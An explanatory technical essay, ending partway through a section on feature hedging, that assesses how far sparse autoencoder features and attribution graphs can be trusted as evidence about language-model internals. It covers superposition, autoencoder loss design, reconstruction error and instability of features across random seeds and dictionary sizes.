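# How reliable sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs are as evidence about what happens inside neural networks

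## What is being explained, and four different claims about it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Its developers choose the design and the training method, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody knows in advance what procedure those weights will carry out. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out that procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

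A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network used to break the model under study into parts. It describes the model's internal state as a short list of active "features", which people then label. An attribution graph links these features into a diagram of how the model produced one particular output. The results are easy to read, and perhaps easy to over-interpret. Suppose a feature is active on happy film reviews, a researcher labels it "sentiment", and the graph has an arrow from it to the output word "great". Researchers would still need to check whether the model contains such a part and, separately, whether that part did what the arrow suggests.

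### Inside a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a description of this stack that interpretability researchers still use. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

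Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the word "it" can copy information from the stream at "movie", six words earlier. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a table of weights, applies a simple function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second table of weights. The values between the two multiplications are the MLP neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

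An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. In the residual stream, this list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Even so, the stream has few dimensions for the number of neurons that add to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer network, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one.

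### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Reading an activation one number at a time sometimes works in image networks, where some neurons respond to curves and little else. It has worked less well in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic, and its value alone does not show which of them is present.

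The residual stream is even harder to interpret because its individual coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change the coordinates without changing the network's behaviour.

### Directions and superposition

If concepts do not correspond to single coordinates, they may correspond to directions, which are fixed combinations of coordinates. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states it as *f*(*x*) = *A z*(*x*), where *x* is the input text, *f*(*x*) is the activation, each column of the matrix *A* is one direction, and *z*(*x*) is a list of nonnegative strengths, nearly all of them zero. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of a few directions.

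How much of a network fits that description is an empirical question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every concept that a network uses has its own direction, from a weak form, in which some concepts do. Some models provide counterexamples to the strong form by arranging the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models. The weak form has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute because finding one concept without its own direction doesn't show that other concepts lack one.

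Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and set of test data. A network that learned from records of the board game Othello shows why the concept must be stated. Researchers first used a linear formula to read from the network's activations whether a square held a black or a white disc, and got 62 to 75% accuracy. When they instead read whether the disc was "mine" or "yours", accuracy reached 99%. The board state did lie along directions, but these corresponded to "mine" and "yours" rather than to black and white.

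Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a network could represent three concepts in two dimensions by giving positive sentiment the direction (1, 0), French text the direction (−½, √3/2) and computer code the direction (−½, −√3/2). These directions are arrows 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for red, green and blue. The network could store several concepts at once by multiplying each arrow by the concept's strength and adding the results. It could then read a concept back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's arrow and replacing any negative result with zero.

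| Concepts present, with strengths | Stored vector | Readout: sentiment, French, code |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Sentiment 1, French 1 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, 0 |
| Sentiment 1, French ⅔, code ⅔ | (⅓, 0) | ⅓, 0, 0 |
| Sentiment ⅓ | (⅓, 0) | ⅓, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, the readout recovers it exactly. When two are active, it identifies the right pair, but at half strength. Three are too many, because a strongly positive text with a good deal of French and code produces the same vector as a mildly positive text with neither, and no readout could tell them apart. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few concepts are active at a time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, given sparsity, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read them with a linear formula.

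Training can produce superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). When all the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers cautioned, however, that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

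Polysemantic neurons are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it, because training can favour them even when no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off neuron and four concepts that never occur together, each followed by its own token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two unrelated concepts, so training would favour the second arrangement. Some researchers also dispute that neurons are as poor a unit of analysis as this history suggests.

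### From an activation to a conclusion

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from many activations, and then describes each new activation as a sum of a few of those directions. Researchers use "feature" both for the units of this dictionary and for whatever the network itself represents, which assumes that the two match. Strictly, a feature is one learned unit of a dictionary, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies by input. A model variable is a quantity that the network itself computes and uses, whether or not any feature captures it.

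Suppose a researcher concludes from the "sentiment" feature that the model judged a review to be positive. The reasoning goes from activation to dictionary, feature, label, causal role, circuit and finally conclusion, and any of these steps can be wrong even if the others are right.

The researcher may have taken the activation from the wrong position in the text. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models collect information about sentiment at punctuation and neutral words, such as commas and the noun "movie", so someone who looked only at "wonderful" would miss much of it. The dictionary may lack a direction for sentiment, or leave it in the reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the features do not explain. It may also spread sentiment over several features. A narrower feature, such as one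 for praise of actors, may activate in place of the sentiment feature on some plainly positive sentences. Finally, the label may be wrong, because a researcher who has seen only the twenty strongest examples, all from film reviews, cannot tell whether the feature responds to sentiment or to the vocabulary of film reviews.

An accurate label doesn't show what the network does with the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues note that a feature may predict sentiment, help steer it, or mediate the model's own sentiment decision. Prediction can be tested on fresh texts whose sentiment is known. Testing steering requires an intervention, which is a change to the activation during a run. For example, researchers can strengthen the feature and see whether the output becomes more positive.

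Showing that the feature carries the model's own judgement requires showing that the unedited network relies on it. The most informative texts are those the network gets wrong. If the network misclassifies a sarcastic review as praise, a feature that carries its judgement should register "positive", while one that only tracks the true tone should not. In philosophy, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise requires that an internal representation carry information, be used by the system, and be able to misrepresent.

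Tigges and colleagues tested several of these claims in small models, using a direction derived from short lists of positive and negative words rather than from a learned dictionary of features. Tokens at the extremes of the direction had the expected sentiment in 78 to 89% of cases, depending on how the direction was computed. When they added the direction in reverse, the model's continuations of a glowing review turned negative. When they removed it, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film-review sentences. These results are good evidence that the model uses the direction, but weaker evidence about the model's misjudgements. They also swapped the direction's value between positive and negative phrases, which flipped the model's answer 53.5% of the time, but they had first discarded the 17% of examples that the model misclassified.

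An intervention can change a network's output as expected and still mislead us about how the network normally produces that output. Building on an argument by Makelov and colleagues, Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with an activation of three numbers. In sentiment terms, a positive review produces (2, 0, 1) and a negative one (0, 0, 0), and the rest of the network adds the second and third numbers, so the reviews score 1 and 0. The first number tracks sentiment but doesn't affect the score. The second could affect the score but is normally zero. Copying the positive review's value along the direction (1, 1, 0) into the negative review changes the activation to (1, 1, 0) and raises the score to 1, as if the edit had found the sentiment variable. But the third number, which alone determines the score in the unedited network, is still 0.

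A circuit adds claims about which features affect which others. An arrow between two features deserves more trust if an intervention has confirmed the effect than if the features are just active together. But an intervention can miss a real effect, since removing a feature may leave the output unchanged when a parallel pathway does the same job.

The remaining step is to generalize from the tested prompts to the model as a whole. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in which strengthening a sentiment circuit improved the classification of film reviews. With one wording of the prompt, F1, an accuracy score out of 100, rose by 37.19 points from 45.29. With another, it rose by only 2.96 points from 86.43. The second wording left less room for improvement, but the experiment does not establish that this is why the gain was smaller.

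### Four claims and the evidence for each

The survey separates four claims that are easy to run together.

Recoverability is whether a method finds the underlying structure when that structure is known in advance. In practice, this is tested on artificial data, because the true structure of a real language model isn't known. In one test with 128 known directions, an autoencoder that kept 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of the directions, while the same design with 50 features per input recovered 23.4%.

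Semantic interpretability is whether a feature's description correctly predicts when the feature is active or what it does. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether an explanation shows computations that the original network performs. Usefulness is whether a method does a stated task better than simpler alternatives. It depends on the task, and a feature that helps with one task can hurt another. Engineers strengthen language-identity features to make a model answer in a chosen language, but remove them to make a search system match documents across languages.

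None of these claims implies the others. For example, a sentiment feature could classify reviews very accurately even if the network doesn't use it to produce its output. A dictionary might also capture a variable that the network uses constantly but that nobody can put into words.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also grade the evidence, giving each grade to a particular claim in a particular setting rather than to a whole paper. Their table has two rows for usefulness, one for prediction and one for control, and no row for recoverability.

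| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label fits the feature | Someone read the label off selected texts on which the feature is active | The label predicts, for new texts, where the feature is active and where it is not | The label survives texts designed to break it and does not fit similar features equally well |
| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new data, next to a relevant baseline | Accuracy on other kinds of data, with calibrated confidence, rivals that had the same labels, and checks for leaks and confounders |
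| The feature has a role in the network's computation | Features are active together, or behaviour changes after an edit without proper controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Text pairs that differ in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| The feature can control behaviour | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Rival methods with equally careful selection, plus measurements of robustness, side effects and persistence |

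Features are often presented with a page of the texts that activate them most strongly. Such a page is only weak evidence for a feature's label and no evidence for the claims in the other rows. Tigges and colleagues give much stronger evidence for the role of their sentiment direction in the computation. They predicted the effect of their interventions, used pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment, and traced part of the effect to the commas. They also edited activations directly, without a dictionary, so they had no reconstruction error to control for. The same claim about a sparse autoencoder's feature requires that control.

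## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder learns its features during training, which adjusts them until the activations rebuilt from them come close to the originals. Researchers do not supply a list of concepts in advance.

### The method step by step

Researchers first pick a layer of the model, run a large body of text through the model, and store that layer's activation at each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used between 5 and 9 billion tokens of educational web text for each of three small Qwen models from Alibaba. The choice of text matters because a concept that rarely appears in it is unlikely to get a feature.

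Each activation then goes through an encoder and a decoder:

*z* = σ(*E*(*h* − *c*) + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the list of feature strengths and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Each row of *E* holds the weights that compute one feature's score, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero. In the simplest version it is ReLU, which sets only the negative scores to zero. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, so the decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's strength and adds up the results. Each feature therefore has separate weights for detecting it and for writing it back, and these can differ.

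The dictionary has far more features than the activation has numbers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of openly released dictionaries. Those for the model Qwen3-8B describe an activation of 4,096 numbers with about 64,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active on any token.

Training compares *ĥ* with *h* and changes the weights to reduce a loss. The original version of the loss is

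‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which favors accurate copying. Minimizing this term alone wouldn't make activations easier to interpret. A dictionary with one feature for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part would copy every activation perfectly, but its features would be as unreadable as the original coordinates. The second term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, which favors short descriptions. Minimizing it alone would switch every feature off. Researchers choose λ to balance the two terms.

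The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but neither term rewards finding the variables the model uses. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case in which a dictionary with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own direction. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but it would reveal no structure.

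The argument for using this loss is that it works as a proxy for interpretability. Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a lower loss tended to go with more interpretable features, though they called the loss an imperfect measure (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). Their finding supports semantic interpretability but leaves open whether the network uses those features.

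### Two codes for one activation

The loss can fail to determine which features the network actually uses. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the network uses the first for positive sentiment and the second for the topic of film. A very positive film review produces (1.4, 1.4). The dictionary has four features with these directions: "sentiment" (1, 0), "film" (0, 1), "rave review" (0.8, 0.6) and "film fandom" (0.6, 0.8).

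| Active features, with strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Number active | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment 1.4, film 1.4 | (1.4, 1.4) | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Rave review 1, film fandom 1 | (1.4, 1.4) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rave review 1.96 | (1.57, 1.18) | 0.08 | 1 | 1.96 |

The description in terms of sentiment and film matches what the network computes, but "rave review" plus "film fandom" reconstructs the activation just as exactly, with the same number of features and a smaller sum of strengths. With λ = 0.1, the L1 loss is 0.28 for sentiment and film, 0.20 for the two blended features, and 0.27 for "rave review" alone, so training favours the blends. If the penalty is instead 0.1 for each active feature, the three losses are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.18, and "rave review" alone has the lowest loss, so neither penalty favours the description that matches the network.

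Other texts can correct this, because the same dictionary has to reconstruct the activations from all of them. A happy restaurant review might produce (1.4, 0). The "sentiment" feature alone reconstructs that exactly, while the two blended features leave a squared error of at least 0.71 because their strengths can't be negative. So training favors a sentiment feature if happy texts are often about something other than film. Even then, the sentiment feature may not activate on the film review. Which features the autoencoder learns, and when they activate, depends on which things occur together in the training text as well as on what the network computes.

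The same thing happens in trained autoencoders. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes artificial data built from 12 known directions, one of which was active only when another was. The autoencoder trained on this data had a limit on the number of active features instead of an L1 penalty, but its features still mixed those two directions.

Some researchers also train the dictionary to preserve the network's behaviour. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical report on Google's open dictionaries, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) briefly retrained some of them with a penalty on changes in the model's predictions when *ĥ* replaces *h*. This should help the dictionary keep whatever matters for the output. It would not help in the example, though, because sentiment plus film gives the same *ĥ* as "rave review" plus "film fandom", and therefore the same predictions.

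### Choosing which features stay active

Most of the later versions change the rule for which features stay active. Each rule carries an assumption about how activations are put together.

| Version | Which features stay active | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | All features with positive scores; the penalty pushes strengths down | The sum of strengths is a fair measure of complexity |
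| TopK | The *k* highest scores on each token | Every token needs the same number of features |
| BatchTopK | The highest *B* × *k* scores across a batch of *B* tokens | Tokens need *k* features on average, and scores on different tokens are comparable |
| JumpReLU | Each feature whose score exceeds its own learned threshold | One cut-off per feature suits all texts |
| Matryoshka | Any of these rules, applied to nested dictionaries | A small set of general features should work without the finer ones |

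The L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are. If the best strength for a single feature of unit length is *a*, the penalty lowers it to *a* − λ/2, the value of *z* that minimizes (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*. Gao and colleagues checked for this by keeping the same features active and refitting only their strengths. The strengths rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but showed no such bias in TopK ones. Training can also reduce the penalty by making strengths small and directions long, so Templeton and colleagues penalized each strength multiplied by the length of its direction.

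TopK drops the penalty, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly. Every token then gets the same number, whether it is a comma or part of a dense legal phrase, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a budget for the whole batch, so that complex tokens could take more features and simple ones fewer. During training, a token's features then depend on which other tokens are in its batch. BatchTopK switches to a single fixed threshold after training to avoid this dependence in use, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

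*Priors in Time* (2025) derives the statistical models implicit in TopK and BatchTopK. Both models treat the features on one token as independent of those on any other. This assumption doesn't hold for running text, where neighbouring words usually share a subject, a language and a tone.

JumpReLU's penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no usable gradient, so researchers train with an approximate one. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on features active very often, which removed every feature that was active on more than 10% of tokens. If the network computes something relevant to a quarter of all tokens, a dictionary trained this way has to split it across several features or leave it out.

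Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, requires the first few thousand features to reconstruct the activation on their own, a larger set that includes them to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Specialized features outside the first set can't fill gaps in its reconstruction, so a narrow feature should be less likely to take over from a general one. McDougall and colleagues also used this method.

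No rule for choosing which features stay active performs best on every measure. In the comparisons that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU were mixed on how much each harmed the model's predictions. Performance can also depend heavily on whether a method's assumptions are right. In tests on artificial data, a method that sets targets in advance for how often its features should be active recovered all of the known directions when the targets covered the true frequencies, and 3.9% of them when they did not.

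The researcher also chooses the number of active features, and no single value is best. Gao and colleagues found that with more active features, simple patterns of words explained each feature less well, but single features became better, up to a point, at predicting known properties of the text.

### From a one-layer model to open dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a one-layer transformer that each appeared to have a single meaning. Cunningham and colleagues did similar work on other language models that year, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) credits them with showing that features could be easier to interpret than single neurons. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model.

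In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One feature was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. "Dead" features, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, so only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were active at least once in the sample.

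A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They cut the share of dead features to 7% by starting each feature with matching encoder and decoder weights and adding a loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining error. They found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

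Training at this scale is expensive, so many researchers use dictionaries that others have released. Google's first Gemma Scope and the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B came out in 2024. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and its dictionaries have up to a million features. It also includes transcoders, which are related tools that imitate part of the network. In 2026, *Qwen-Scope* added dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters, and He and colleagues added dictionaries for versions of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions. Interest in the method had cooled somewhat by then. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had made fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

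### What the features leave out

The reconstruction error is the difference *h* − *ĥ*. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If that distance is 10 and the average squared error is 3.5, 35% of the variance is unexplained and the dictionary explains the other 65%. Each of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65%.

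Explained variance gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that most affect the output. Researchers therefore also replace *h* with *ĥ*, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The two measures don't always improve together. When He and colleagues raised the target number of active features from 80 to 160, explained variance barely changed, but the model's predictions generally improved.

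The comparison also depends on where in the model the dictionary is applied. McDougall et al. found that dictionaries on the residual stream harmed the model's predictions more than dictionaries on attention outputs did, while He et al. found the reverse. The two studies used different models and recorded the attention output at different points, so it isn't clear what explains the disagreement.

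A common measure of how much a reconstruction harms the model's predictions makes the harm look small. It sets the model's normal loss at 100% and its loss with the activation replaced by zeros at 0%. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the normal loss were 2 and the zeroed loss were 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 would also score 98.2%, yet an increase of 0.18 can be a large loss of ability. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts equally well. They found it was about 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so GPT-4 running on those reconstructions is a considerably weaker model.

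Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell steadily as dictionaries grew, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted their data much better than one that approaches zero. They suggested that activations might contain noise or other structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the reconstruction error of open dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and an even larger share of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. So the error is systematic rather than random, and dictionaries seem to consistently fail to learn some parts of the activation.

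The remaining, nonlinear part of the error is more worrying for the method. As the dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held fixed, this part stayed about the same size in the middle layers and shrank somewhat in other layers. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part contains features that a larger dictionary would learn, while much of the nonlinear part may not be a sum of directions. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part, which left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. This fits their suggestion, but the difference is too small to settle the question.

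What the features miss still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Earlier, Gurnee had found that reconstruction errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same size, and called them "pathological". In later experiments, this difference disappeared when the comparison used changes that pointed from one real activation towards another, instead of in random directions. Reconstruction errors may therefore be no worse than other changes along directions that the network normally uses.

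Better encoding reduces the error only a little. The encoder computes all the feature strengths in one pass, without searching for the best combination. When Engels and colleagues replaced it with a search over the same dictionary, unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed. They also tried to predict the error from the reconstructions of the components that feed into the layer, but could account for at most about 10% of it.

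## Whether different dictionaries find the same features

The list of features found in a network changes considerably when a dictionary is trained from different random starting weights or made larger. If features are real parts of the network, the starting weights should make little difference, and a larger dictionary should add features without changing those that a smaller one found. Researchers disagree about whether better training would remove most of this variation or whether no single correct list exists.

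### Counting matches

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no special relation to feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore compare features by their directions, usually using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the small language model GPT-2, rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

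Most studies count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Some match each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several features can share one neighbour. Others pair the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter count, in which comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder directions must give the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7.

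Even so, 0.7 is a lenient threshold. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two features can match even if about half of one's squared length is perpendicular to the other. In the earlier film example, "sentiment" (1, 0) and "rave review" (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, and so do "film" and "film fandom". A dictionary with the two pure features would therefore count as a perfect match for a dictionary with the two blends.

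### Runs that differ only in the random seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared two dictionaries with different seeds, the numbers that fix their random starting weights. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By the stricter count, only 42% of the features matched. For dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

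The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the others. Some unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

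Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and were trained on a different site in a different model, and features had to match only in their decoder directions.

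The unstable features also contributed less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still made both the reconstruction and the predictions far worse. Labels for unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

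Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run. This may be because the network uses a region with no preferred directions. Many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well, for example, and the seed may determine which set the dictionary learns. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same pattern in artificial data, though they note that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

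In dictionaries trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatically generated labels could still score well. This is good evidence that agreement between runs reflects something the network learned in training. If the autoencoder's design or the text alone produced the agreement, it should have appeared in the random network too.

### Training for agreement

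Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have been too pessimistic about agreement between runs and should report it as routinely as reconstruction error. They measure agreement by pairing the features from two runs one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. They trained several dictionary designs on the residual stream of Pythia 160M, with three runs each, and selected the settings that gave the highest agreement. With those settings, TopK dictionaries reached an agreement of 0.80.

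About 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the features matched, because pairs that are all fairly similar could produce the same average. Agreement depended heavily on how common a feature was, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. When a language model compared the labels of paired features on a scale of 1 to 10, the most similar pairs averaged 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

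Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If a dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly as a combination of *k* features, and no other such combination gives the same activation, then with enough suitable data any two runs must learn the same directions. Real dictionaries don't meet these conditions because their reconstructions contain errors. The theory also guarantees agreement only with an enormous amount of data, more than 10³⁶⁰ activations for 16,384 features with 64 active, though far fewer might be enough in practice.

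The results conflict on which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues got the highest agreement from TopK and BatchTopK, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, 81% of ReLU features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, but the ReLU dictionary explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active features, which lowered their average agreement and may explain part of the difference.

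Newer training methods raise agreement further. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that dictionaries of 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B are more similar across seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that poor estimates of feature strengths make dictionaries diverge. It replaces the encoder throughout training with a search for the best feature strengths for each activation, which made dictionaries more consistent for both vision and language models.

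Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's recurrence across dictionaries does not by itself validate what the feature means. If the training loss favours a "rave review" feature over a "sentiment" feature, it may do so in every run. Dictionaries can also be similar because they share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, which may help explain why another team found matching features in adjacent layers.

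### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes what it finds. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it would be harmless if larger dictionaries only refined what smaller ones found.

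In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find canonical features, meaning features that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

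Larger dictionaries contained both finer versions of the smaller dictionaries' features and features that the smaller ones lacked. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for "make sure" whose cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the 768-feature dictionary was only about 0.3. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete as well as coarser.

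Some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in smaller ones, which suggested that the larger dictionaries had combined features rather than split them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine features for combinations such as "blue square" need only one active at a time. A larger dictionary trained to keep few features active may therefore learn the nine combinations instead of the six individual colours and shapes.

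To check whether features are combinations of simpler ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary. It represented each direction as a sum of an average of about four "meta-features". A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's meta-features, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

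This shows that many directions have meaningful parts, but not that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. A network could represent Einstein as a single concept and still place its direction near those for science and Germany. The meta-features also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

### Narrow dictionaries blend features

When a dictionary is too small to represent every concept separately, it mixes correlated concepts into one feature (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

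Suppose a network represents music with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the music is jazz. Jazz is the subject of 10% of texts, and other music is the subject of 30%. A dictionary with only one feature could learn the music direction exactly, but it would miss the jazz part on 10% of texts, giving an average squared error of 0.10. The direction (0.96, 0.29), which mixes in some jazz, has an average error of 0.07. Training therefore favours the blend, even though it wrongly adds a little jazz to every text about other music.

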